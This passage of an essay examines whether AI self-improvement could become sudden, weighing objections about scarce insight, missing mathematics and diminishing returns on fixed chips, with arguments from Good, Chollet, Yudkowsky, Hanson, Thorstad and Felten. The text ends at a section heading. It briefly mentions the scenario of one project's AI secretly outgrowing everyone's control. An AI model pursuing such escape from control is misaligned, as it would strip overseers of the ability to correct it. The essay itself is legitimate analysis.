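# Is sudden AI self-improvement plausible? Scarce insight, new mathematics and fixed hardware

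## The feedback loop and the three objections to it

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

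Good was writing about a machine that nobody knew how to build. Today's version of the argument concerns large language models and the companies that train them. A better AI system can do more of the research labour, meaning the thinking, coding and analysis that go into AI research. More research labour turns up better algorithms and training data, which produce a better AI system that can do still more research labour. This feedback loop is usually called recursive self-improvement.

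People use the term "recursive self-improvement" differently, though. METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some writers apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models, while others keep it for strong feedback. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, requires a system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". An AI company whose engineers fix bugs with a chatbot meets the loosest definition but is far from meeting Anthropic's. So two people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

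### What goes into a better model

A developer makes a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict text, word by word, from an enormous quantity of it. In post-training, the developer makes this predictor useful. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) describes one common method, in which the developer gives the model coding or mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, then reinforces the kind of output that led to correct answers. Both stages take a huge number of arithmetic operations, and the total is the model's training compute.

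Before a company commits its chips to a large training run, its researchers need some idea of what will work. So they train smaller models, change one thing at a time and compare the results. The computing power used for these trials is called experiment compute. It may come from the same chips as training compute, which is used to produce the finished model.

Research labour consists of deciding what to try and then carrying it out. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work according to the two main research jobs at leading AI companies. Research engineers write the code for experiments, monitor them for crashes, look for bugs and assemble datasets. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design the experiments, try to explain unexpected results and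 decide which ideas get the compute. The two jobs overlap in practice, but it is easy to imagine AI taking over most of the engineering while people keep the science, and much of the later argument depends on that possibility.

Algorithms and data can improve in many different ways, so researchers usually compare improvements by how much training compute they save. Suppose a company needs 10²⁵ operations to train a model to some level of performance. Its researchers then find a better way to filter the training data and can reach the same performance with a quarter as many operations. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. If the company uses the new method with the full 10²⁵ operations, it gets a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ operations the old way. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in the field, defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by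 the efficiency gain. In this example, effective compute quadruples without any new chips.

The unit is useful but a bit crude, because it treats the gain as one number when some methods are scale-dependent, meaning their gain grows with the size of the training run. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, distinguishes improvements in efficiency from improvements in capability. An efficiency improvement means a new model uses fewer resources to do roughly what an old one did, while a capability improvement means it does something earlier models did badly or could not do. The unit works better for efficiency, because capability improvements are much harder to quantify, though they may well be more important.

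Better software then feeds back into research labour in two ways. It can make the AI researchers more capable, or it can reduce the computing power each one needs, so that more copies can run on the same chips. A company can combine the two in any proportion, but it is unclear whether a thousand extra copies would be as useful as one better researcher.

### Automation, speed-up and explosion

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, describes the scenario at the centre of most of the current debate, in which AI improves itself faster as it gets smarter, until past some threshold it becomes godlike almost at once. This scenario contains three separate claims, and a person can accept the earlier ones without accepting the later ones.

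Automating AI research means that AI systems take over some or all of the tasks of research scientists and engineers. This does not by itself determine the pace of research. A laboratory could replace every researcher with software and still wait just as long for its experiments to finish, saving only on salaries.

Speed-up means that research goes faster after automation than before. The case for it is fairly intuitive, since a company can run far more AI researchers than it could hire human ones, and they work around the clock. But a speed-up is a one-time increase, in which progress could jump to several times its old rate and then stay there or slow down.

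An explosion means that progress keeps accelerating after the jump. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives a usable test for acceleration, which is whether each increment of capability arrives more quickly than the last. Each improvement adds research labour, which shortens the wait for the next one, but it also uses up an easy discovery, which lengthens the wait. The parameter r, the returns to research, shows which effect is stronger.

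The table illustrates the difference with invented numbers for how many months a laboratory needs for each successive doubling of its software efficiency.

| | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Total for a sixteenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Automation, no speed-up | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Speed-up that fades | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 |
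| Speed-up that holds | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Explosion | 2 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 5.5 |

The bottom three rows all begin with a doubling in two months instead of six, so an observer at that point could not tell which row the laboratory was in. Even after four doublings, the explosion is only two and a half months ahead of the steady speed-up. Ten doublings, roughly a thousandfold gain, take 20 months in the steady speed-up and about seven and a half in the explosion. Toner and colleagues call the fading row a "fizzle", in which automation keeps rising but the research no longer yields enough to drive further compounding, and capabilities level off fairly early.

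In the explosion row, each doubling takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so the total never passes eight months however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means efficiency becomes infinite in month eight, so the pattern must break down before then. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) shows that growth towards infinity in a finite time is harder to get than recent models borrowed from economics would suggest, because the time needed to go once round the loop has to shrink rapidly towards zero. Ord also describes a class of growth that is faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time. Showing that efficiency cannot become infinite therefore does not rule out accelerating growth.

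Usage is loose on this point too. Davidson and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" even without any acceleration, provided that replacing people with AI makes progress much faster. The narrower sense has the advantage of leaving room for positions that people hold. For example, Nathan Lambert argues without contradiction in the essay *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but does not lead to a fast takeoff.

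### Why the test case keeps the chips fixed

A fast takeoff is the passage from AI that matches human researchers to AI far beyond them within about a year or less. The term describes how long the passage takes, while "explosion" describes accelerating progress, so either can happen without the other. A large enough speed-up could carry AI far past human researchers in ten months at a steady rate, and an acceleration that starts slowly could take a decade to have much effect.

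Older discussions measured takeoff by economic growth. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts a dispute between two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. Christiano defined gradual change as world output doubling over some complete four-year interval before it first doubled within a single year. One of Yudkowsky's objections was that regulation can keep a working technology out of the economic statistics for years. That is a decent reason to define takeoff by research ability instead, since a company might have systems far better than any human researcher while factories, hospitals and government offices operated much as before.

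How sudden self-improvement could be depends largely on what the AI is improving. Davidson and colleagues distinguish three feedback loops: one in which AI improves software, one in which it designs better chips, and one in which AI and robots build more chips. Each involves a delay that intelligence alone does not remove. Training a new leading model takes about three months, though post-training an existing one takes much less. Introducing a new chip technology into factories and producing enough chips to matter takes many months. Building new factories takes years.

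A takeoff that has to wait for factories is therefore very unlikely to happen within a year. Only the software loop runs fast enough, so the argument about suddenness has settled on an artificial case called a software intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates through better algorithms and data alone while the stock of chips stays fixed. Nobody expects chip production to halt when AI research is automated. Forethought assumes fixed hardware to isolate the software loop, and points out that growing hardware would make some kind of explosion more likely than the fixed-chip analysis implies. If the software loop turned out to be too weak, that would rule out only the sudden version. Davidson and colleagues think that chip design and production could still drive a slower explosion later.

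Training time slows even the software loop. If every generation needs a three-month training run, only four generations fit in a year, so sudden improvement would require either very large steps or shorter runs. Forethought suggests that runs could get shorter, since a more efficient algorithm reaches the same performance with less computing. But keeping the loop fast would use up part of each efficiency gain, leaving less for making models more capable. Post-training partly avoids this tradeoff, because it can improve a model without a new run from scratch.

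### Where the objections strike

Toner and colleagues found that the people at their workshop kept talking past one another. Those who expected rapid progress would blame an apparent bottleneck on poor software tools that better ones would soon replace. Those who expected slow progress would reply that the tasks AI had automated so far were unusually easy to specify and check, so quick success on them only meant reaching the next bottleneck sooner. Each side could explain almost any new evidence. It helps to tie each objection to a particular step of the loop, because it is then easier to test.

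**Scarce insight.** On this view, important advances in AI come from rare creative ideas, and a better AI system supplies more coding and more experiments but not more of those ideas. The objection targets the step from better AI to more research labour, because the labour that grows is not the kind that is scarce. The scarce part may be invention itself, or it may be research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth testing before the results are in. Even Good made a similar distinction. In a remark on the quotation site organism.earth, he says the machine has the advantage in routine calculation and "man has the advantage in imagination".

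The strength of this objection depends on how much of the work still needs people. Toner and colleagues connect the objection with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science about systems in which only some parts get faster. If AI makes nine-tenths of a research project instantaneous and people still need as long as ever for the last tenth, the whole project goes only ten times faster. That limits the feedback loop, though a tenfold speed-up would still be dramatic. Toner and colleagues also describe a version of the objection in which people continue to have work to do, because further progress calls for new kinds of human contribution each time AI masters the old ones.

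**Needed mathematics.** The next qualitative step in AI may require a theory that does not exist yet, and trial and error may be no substitute for it. This objection challenges the loop's step from research labour to better algorithms, since even many talented researchers, human or artificial, could be stuck without the theory. Good's paper set a similar condition, that people needed to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both before anyone could design an ultraintelligent machine. The objection holds only if better AI has to wait for new mathematics and AI cannot produce that mathematics in good time. Impressive theorems from an AI system are evidence against the second condition, but they contribute to the loop only if somebody can use such mathematics to find a better way of training models.

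**Diminishing returns on fixed hardware.** This objection applies even if the AI researchers have brilliant ideas and all the mathematics they want. They still have to test the ideas, and a fixed stock of chips can run only so many experiments at once. The easiest discoveries also tend to come first, so each further gain takes more work than the last. These limits slow the step from research labour to better algorithms, where labour multiplies but compute for experiments does not. How much they slow it depends on how far extra thinking can substitute for missing compute. Fixed hardware also limits the step from better algorithms to better AI, because the final training run cannot grow, and a scale-dependent method may show most of its value only in a run larger than the company's chips can support.

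## The view that progress waits on rare insights

Many people who doubt that AI can suddenly improve itself are happy to grant that it will write the code and run the experiments. What they doubt is that any company can order unusual ideas in advance. Laid out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Large advances in AI come from new paradigms, meaning new basic ways of building a system that learns.
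2. Ideas for new paradigms are rare, even when many able people are looking for them.
3. An AI system trained on existing work is at its weakest in producing such ideas.
4. So automating the rest of AI research leaves the bottleneck in place.

The clearest sign that AI needs a new paradigm is how slowly it learns. Transformer's July 2026 article *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* compares a teenager, who learns to drive with something like 20 hours of practice, with Waymo's self-driving cars, which needed many orders of magnitude more. Optimists and sceptics about self-improving AI mostly agree that AI needs new discoveries to reach general human ability, but they disagree about how long those discoveries will take. Tom Davidson of Forethought expects them to come quickly, because human learning already proves that something much better is possible. That is a good reason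 to think a better method exists, but it is weak evidence about how hard the method is to find.

The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that a fairly small difference in ability separated the computing pioneer Alan Turing from an average person, and that this difference led to the computer. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) replies that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing intelligent machines. If that is right, a company could make its AI systems more intelligent in the ordinary sense without giving them Turing's rare ability to design such machines.

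Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy institute GovAI, told Transformer that finding new paradigms is "precisely the kind of thing" that even a very good automated researcher will be less good at. A plausible reason is that companies can't train models to find paradigms the way they train them on mathematics and coding problems with checkable answers, because there are only a handful of historical examples and a good paradigm may look unpromising for years. Reed's remark is a prediction, but researchers have begun to test AI systems' research ideas directly.

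Even if all of this is true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because more researchers could produce rare insights more often. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a thousand leading researchers find one new paradigm every ten years, and that each has the same small, independent chance of finding it. A company running 100,000 AI researchers with that same chance would find a new paradigm about every five weeks. If each AI researcher had only a hundredth of a person's chance, all 100,000 would do no better than the thousand people. So the conclusion holds only if AI is much worse than people at having such ideas.

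The view could also hold if extra researchers added little to the chance of finding an insight. Copies of one model share the same training and probably the same blind spots, so a hundred thousand of them might all overlook the same idea. An idea may also have to wait for an experimental result or an earlier idea, and adding researchers does little to shorten that wait.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky on whether brains are the bottleneck

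François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, published *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* in November 2017. He argued that a mind depends on its body, its tools and the culture around it, so improving the mind alone achieves little. This is a broader claim than that ideas are scarce. He wrote that human brains were "never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. He expected civilisation as a whole to build superhuman AI over centuries, and thought that AI would be no more able than an individual person to build something greater than itself.

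Chollet had two main pieces of evidence. The first was that people with exceptionally high IQs do not solve the great open problems, though we would expect them to if brainpower were what mattered. The second was that science seems to advance at a steady pace however much people invest in it. He judged that physics progressed about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the previous half-century.

Within two weeks, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he founded. On high IQs, he objected that all human brains are nearly the same. The mathematician John von Neumann's brain was not a hundred times larger than other people's or ten thousand times faster, so we can learn little from his career about what such a brain could do. By Chollet's logic,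 he argued, someone could have looked at the cleverest chimpanzees and concluded that no human would ever walk on the Moon.

Yudkowsky's favourite counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. After three days it was far better than any human player, without using the past games that human masters learn from. This is strong evidence that a machine can sometimes do without a civilisation's accumulated knowledge, but weaker evidence about new paradigms. Every game of Go ends with a winner, so the program got an enormous amount of reliable feedback, whereas a researcher may need a large training run to test a single new idea about learning. Yudkowsky asked why anyone should expect a sharp line between Go and general reasoning, and the difference in how much computation it takes to get feedback seems a decent reason.

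Yudkowsky also tried to quantify the bottleneck. He guessed that if AI researchers' brains ran a thousand times faster while their computers stayed the same, progress might be only 50 times faster, because the researchers would have to make do with smaller experiments. He thought that making the computers a thousand times faster instead would speed up progress by a factor of five at most. These are guesses, but they show where he disagrees with Chollet. If brains were never a bottleneck, the faster researchers should make hardly any difference, which is hard to believe.

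Another of Yudkowsky's examples partly supports the other side. The chess champion Garry Kasparov once beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky took this to show that human brains combine so badly that a single better mind can beat a crowd. But it also shows that adding thousands of weaker players was not enough to match Kasparov. A company that adds copies of a good AI researcher could likewise fail to match one exceptional researcher, unless the copies work together much better than people do. Yudkowsky would expect them to, since he blamed the crowd's inefficiency on the slowness of human speech.

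Yudkowsky broadly agreed that science had advanced at a steady pace in recent decades. He attributed this to bureaucracy and to every new human having to learn everything from the beginning, neither of which need apply to software.

Chollet has since changed his position, at least on dates. He described the work of his laboratory, Ndea, in a podcast interview, Lightcone's *How François Chollet Is Building A New Path To AGI* (2026). According to Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of the conversation, he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can learn whatever people can) by 2030, and thinks its core might be under 10,000 lines of code, working on a large store of knowledge. Ndea hopes to replace neural networks with short symbolic programs that explain the data, and to remove people from the cycle of improvement altogether. Chollet gives this a 10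 to 15 per cent chance of working. He still thinks a new paradigm is needed, and The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling* reports his view that simply making models bigger has run its course. But a small group could write a program of 10,000 lines, and it would take them far less than centuries.

Chollet can hold these views without expecting an intelligence explosion. In a separate AI Podcast interview, *François Chollet*, he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing" but said it typically doesn't explode, because improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck.

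Results on Chollet's own tests make the need for a new paradigm less certain. He designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system copes with problems unlike any it has seen. On the first version, as Summify recounts, language models scored under 10 per cent even as developers made them massively larger. Scores jumped when developers released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Later systems nearly solved the second version. Chollet attributes that later success to training loops with checkable rewards, which can make a model more useful without making it better at handling novelty. But a sceptic can offer that explanation after every test, and it becomes less convincing each time.

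### Two meanings of "new mathematics"

The objection that AI needs new mathematics can mean two quite different things, and evidence against one may leave the other untouched.

This view can mean that today's methods lack a theory of learning. Developers find out what works by trial and error, and nobody can derive from first principles how to build a system that learns from little data and copes with new situations. On this reading, someone has to discover that theory before AI can improve qualitatively.

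In one sense the theory already exists, as an example in the MIRI reply illustrates. Chollet had cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the real world contains patterns, so some methods are more general than others in practice. Take the job of predicting a coin that may be biased. A rule named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace says that after $M$ heads and $N$ tails,

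$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{M+1}{M+N+2}$$

After four heads and no tails, the rule gives heads a probability of 5/6. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about 2/3. It can learn any fixed bias this way, but not the order of the flips. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule's probability of heads approaches one third for every flip, while a person soon predicts each flip correctly. Solomonoff induction is more general than either. It considers every program that could have produced the sequence and gives exponentially more weight to shorter programs. It would learn any pattern that a short program can generate, but no real computer can carry it out.

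AI still lacks, then, a theory of learning that works on existing chips. Ndea is attempting one based on the related principle that the shortest description of the data is the most likely to hold for new data. The economist Robin Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher, doubts that there is much theory to find. He wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures (the overall designs of systems) make a huge difference. He expects little useful new theory of intelligence, because being much better at learning means being better at hundreds of specific kinds of learning. If Hanson is right, progress in AI doesn't depend on finding a theory. Developers also built today's language models without one, which suggests that trial and error can achieve a lot.

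The other meaning is that the remaining efficiency gains lie behind hard mathematical problems. Training a model involves a vast number of standard calculations, such as multiplying large tables of numbers, so a more efficient way to do them would save compute. But mathematicians and computer scientists have worked on basic algorithms for a long time, and Thorstad raises the possibility that algorithms and architectures are already close to the best achievable performance. In that case, even solving the mathematical problem might not help, because the answer could be a proof that no faster method exists.

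AI's mathematical results of 2026 are stronger evidence against this second objection than against the first. A question about the fastest way to do a given calculation can be stated precisely, and a computer can check a proposed proof. A missing theory of learning is a different kind of problem, because nobody has yet written down what there is to prove. Much of the work is finding the right definitions, and an AI system could be excellent at proofs without being good at that.

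### Hanson and Yudkowsky on the size of insights

The oldest version of this dispute concerns how big insights are. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about it on Hanson's blog in 2008, then in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011, and MIRI collected the material in a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. ("Foom" is the participants' word for a very sudden takeoff.)

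In the Overcoming Bias post *Debating Yudkowsky*, Hanson wrote that the main issue is how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If there are several very powerful ones, a team might build the first into an AI system that then finds the next one faster than all other research teams combined. The system could rebuild itself around that insight and keep going until it overtook everyone within weeks. If insights are small and numerous, no team gets that far ahead.

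Yudkowsky thought that powerful insights remained to be discovered, based partly on a comparison between people and chimpanzees. The two are close relatives, yet people dominate completely, which suggests that a modest change in a brain's design can have enormous effects. Hanson answered that people gained the ability to accumulate discoveries through culture. Culture brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it, so a fairly small difference could carry people over that threshold without any major new principle of thought. This evidence is limited because the change happened only once and both explanations fit it.

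Yudkowsky and Hanson had a similar exchange about science, which Yudkowsky regarded as an invention that allowed progress in many fields. Hanson replied that people had probably tried similar practices many times before, in communities too small to keep them going. Yudkowsky also took the many known errors in human reasoning as a sign that better designs for minds were possible, while Hanson thought that any mind must give up some accuracy to work quickly and with few resources.

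Hanson based his positive case mostly on the history of innovation. Research finds that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements, and that a broadly useful innovation usually needs many small supporting ones. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* adds that academic progress, measured by citations per paper, is not lumpy in any field. Hanson also thought that most successes in AI came when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation, and that new architecture deserved only a little of the credit. There is now much better data on recent progress than Hanson had, which can be used to check how far this holds for language models.

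In reply to a later book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Hanson compared superintelligence to industry. Someone in the year 1000 who had heard that "industry" was coming and involved iron and coal might have pictured a blacksmith forging an industry and waving it about in the town square. Industry turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places, and Hanson expects the same of superintelligence. In *What are reasonable AI fears?* (2023), he put the chance that one project's AI would suddenly and secretly outgrow everyone's control at much less than one per cent.

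Hanson makes one large exception. In Overcoming Bias' *What Will Be Fifth Meta-Innovation?*, he says that innovation is smooth on the largest scales but "meta-innovation", meaning improvement in the process of innovating, seems very lumpy. Automating research looks a lot like meta-innovation, so one can accept Hanson's account of history and still expect the whole field to speed up suddenly, as long as no single laboratory leaves the others behind.

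Each man's wider picture now looks wrong in places. Hanson told AI Impacts that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, which seems much too long. Yudkowsky's scenario had a small team with little computing power, but the leading models come from companies that spend tens of billions of dollars on computing. Neither mistake shows how big the remaining insights are.

Neither side of the exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky supports the insight objection as it stands. Hanson expected gradual progress because he thought large insights mattered little. But if AI advances through thousands of small improvements, a large automated workforce is well placed to produce them, and the shortage of geniuses hardly matters. Yudkowsky did believe in a few large insights, and he concluded that takeoff would be sudden. Someone who expects slow progress because large insights are rare is combining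 Yudkowsky's premise with Hanson's conclusion, and has to explain why the two are compatible.

### If only one insight is missing

The combination looks weakest when AI lacks only a single idea. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), the book Hanson was answering, uses "recalcitrance" to mean how hard a system is to improve. According to a reading group's summary of the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, recalcitrance could be very low if researchers find one last key insight when much else is ready. While they look for it, other people keep building chips, collecting data and writing software. A learning method discovered in 2035 can use far more of all these than the same method could have used in 2015, so a later discovery produces a bigger jump.

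Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now studies the brain for clues to AI safety, holds a modern version of this view. His *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) revisits the old scenario in which a small team's system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little computing power. Like the sceptics, Byrnes thinks that language models will level off before they become truly dangerous. He expects the real threat to come from a later kind of AI that learns more as the brain does, Shapira reports in *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*. In that interview, Byrnes estimated that getting from the first rough version of such a system to superintelligence would take about 30 person-years of work. Thirty people could do that in a year, or 360 in a month if the work divided up perfectly.

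So Byrnes accepts nearly everything in the insight objection, including the claim that today's methods lack something fundamental, but reaches the opposite conclusion about speed. The disagreement is about what happens after the insight arrives. New technologies usually work badly at first and take years to refine, which would give everyone time to notice. It would also be surprising for an idea worth trillions of dollars to lie undiscovered while thousands of well-paid people searched for it. Smaller ideas do get missed for a long time, as putting wheels on suitcases was, but this seems rare where the profits are huge.

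The objection also depends on when AI needs the missing insight. A fast takeoff starts from AI that matches human researchers. If AI needs the insight to reach that level, waiting for it delays the takeoff but doesn't slow it once it starts. If AI needs further insights after that, AI researchers will be as good as people at finding them, and there will be many more of them than human researchers. The objection therefore predicts a slow takeoff only if AI needs several more large ideas after matching people, and each has to wait for something that extra researchers can't provide.

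Thorstad is not convinced that superintelligence is one missing insight away. He agrees that a single clever piece of software could possibly produce it, and that a lone programmer in a basement might then start and finish the explosion. But he says this merely restates the hope behind the singularity hypothesis, his name for the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become vastly more intelligent than people. To show that this scenario is plausible and not just possible, Bostrom would need evidence that only one insight is missing, and Thorstad finds none in Bostrom's book. A participant in the *Superintelligence 6* reading group made a related complaint that the stockpiles of hardware and data which might make a jump possible are one-offs and seem to have been used up already.

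This seems right as an answer to Bostrom. Nobody has shown that exactly one idea is missing, and Byrnes's 30 person-years is one researcher's estimate of work on a kind of system that doesn't exist yet. The answer is less useful to a sceptic who insists that AI lacks some crucial idea, because that sceptic already accepts the claim Thorstad wants evidence for. Thorstad himself avoids this problem. He doubts a sudden takeoff mainly because he thinks improvements get harder to find as research goes on, whoever does it, and his doubts don't depend on a missing insight.

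## The view that returns shrink too quickly on fixed hardware

Thorstad is willing to suppose that AI will come close to human intelligence and help to design its successors, but he doubts that the improvements will then keep coming faster. Several other critics, including some who work with AI agents every day, hold much the same view. They accept that AI already speeds up AI research, but they think each round of improvement yields less than the one before.

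### How much growth an explosion needs

Thorstad begins by noting that supporters of the singularity hypothesis often have in mind a machine 100 or 1,000 times more intelligent than a person, so growth has to stay fast throughout that gain. If intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years. In a model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, it takes 17.9 months, and intelligence becomes infinite at 18 months.

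Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually good evidence, and a few years of rapid growth don't provide it, because rapid growth often stops. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. Thorstad cites a projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

*Addressing Objections to the Intelligence Explosion* argues that we should expect an explosion because one follows if the trends behind AI progress continue at anything like their current rates. On this view, sceptics bear the burden of showing that the trends will break. The population example is a fair warning against extrapolating trends in this way. But a fast takeoff requires much less than Thorstad's singularity, and it could happen even if growth stalled soon afterwards, long before a thousandfold gain.

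### Ideas get harder to find

In his second argument, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The careless fish near the surface are caught first, and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, but by the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields per acre fell by 15 per cent.

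The best-known study of this pattern is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. They found that research productivity, the amount of progress a given research effort produces, was falling across a range of industries, products and firms. Progress stayed steady only where research effort kept rising.

Computer chips are their most striking case. Thorstad reports that research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014. The number of transistors on a chip still doubled about every two years, in line with Moore's law, because the industry increased its research effort about eighteenfold, or roughly 7 per cent a year for 43 years.

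Thorstad concedes that AIs doing research might avoid part of this decline, because some of it comes from people having to master an ever larger body of knowledge, and AI is good at that. But he says the fishing-out of easy ideas is a feature of the problem, so it would affect AIs too. He also grants that it may not be a severe obstacle to getting "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge, but he worries that even a small decline compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

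Even if all of this is true, growth can still be explosive, because the loop also produces researchers. The chip industry, the standard example of ideas getting harder to find, had to pay for its extra research out of growing budgets. Over those 43 years the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort had to double only a little over four times to keep that going. If chips could have designed chips, so that each doubling of transistors also doubled the number of researchers, effort would have grown far faster than the problem got harder, and progress would have been explosive.

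AI software may have much poorer returns than chips did, and estimates of r for it are still rough. But falling research productivity shows only that r is finite, not whether it is above or below one. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) similarly argues that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each gain takes more work, if enough contributors work in parallel and share their results so that nobody has to repeat them.

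### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad's third argument applies Amdahl's law to the whole process of improving AI. Under this law, a slow step limits how much the whole process can be sped up. Better hardware requires mines, factories, specialised equipment and a great deal of electricity, and if just one of these is hard to speed up, it delays the rest.

His fourth argument is about physics. The best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and at smaller sizes quantum effects start to interfere. Packing more of them into the same area takes more energy, and too much energy overheats the circuit. New chip factories already cost billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet obstacles like these eventually. People may find ways round some of them, but the search takes time.

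These are good reasons to think that chips won't improve a thousandfold overnight. They are much weaker reasons to doubt a software intelligence explosion, which doesn't need better chips. Software must have limits too, but today's methods are probably not very close to them, since people learn from far less practice than AI systems do.

A software bottleneck would be more serious. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how one could work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. If it makes that process a hundred times more efficient, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5, an overall gain of slightly less than a factor of two. Further work on the same process could save at most another 0.5 units, so progress would stall after accelerating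 for a while.

Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt". Low limits on improvement can also cause one. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its efficiency. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making an existing model run faster, and less with designing new architectures. The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* similarly predicts a temporary acceleration, after which the feedback loop "could easily peter out".

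One reply is that a growth spurt ends only if AI stays bad at the other process. A spurt in coding ability could produce a model that is better at designing architectures, so the other process would start to improve too. More AI can't make up for a shortage of experiment compute so easily, but it is unclear how much that shortage matters, because two versions of the model in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gave divergent results.

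### Felten's argument from chess

Thorstad's last argument is that intelligence grows more slowly than its inputs. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers in 2022 would have been about 33 million times more intelligent than those in 1972, which is hard to make sense of. Thorstad also cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of underground oil reservoirs. In each area, exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

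The computer scientist Ed Felten had already turned this pattern into a model of self-improvement, in a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. His example was chess, where a player with an Elo rating 100 points above an opponent's should win about 64 per cent of the time. Over more than thirty years, the ratings of chess programs rose in a nearly straight line, even though chips and chess algorithms were both improving exponentially.

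Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Let $I$ be a machine's intelligence, and suppose that the speed at which it improves itself depends only on the logarithm of $I$:

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = k \ln I$$

For large $t$, intelligence then grows roughly like $t \ln t$, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. A machine with a million units of intelligence would gain only twice as many units per year as a machine with a thousand, because the logarithm of a million is twice the logarithm of a thousand. If the speed of improvement were proportional to $I$ itself, the more intelligent machine would gain a thousand times as many.

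This refutes Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because under a coherent law of returns machines could improve themselves for ever without an explosion. Felten says that whether machine design follows such a law is a question for computational complexity theory, which studies how much more a program can achieve with more computing resources. Having worked in that field, he finds it very plausible that machine design has diminishing returns like those in chess, but he adds that "we can't know for sure".

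One problem is that the result depends on the choice of scale. Elo is logarithmic, so an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten (with a draw counted as half a win). Linear growth in Elo therefore means exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Felten calls Elo the natural measure of skill, which is probably true for ranking players. But there isn't an equally natural measure of skill at designing machines, and the equation gives very different futures depending on which measure we pick.

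The model also leaves out the speed and number of AI researchers. A chess program on a computer twice as fast gains only a modest number of rating points, but it could instead play twice as many games at its old standard. An AI researcher that runs twice as fast can do twice as much thinking in a year. If it doesn't have to wait for experiments, its output should roughly double, so output grows in proportion to speed rather than logarithmically. The self-improvement loop could still fade, but only if ideas get harder to find or experiments take too long.

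Once he had ruled out literally infinite growth, Felten also assumed that exponential growth was the fastest possibility left. He overlooked the class of growth between the two that Ord describes.

### Naam's estimate of how strong the loop is

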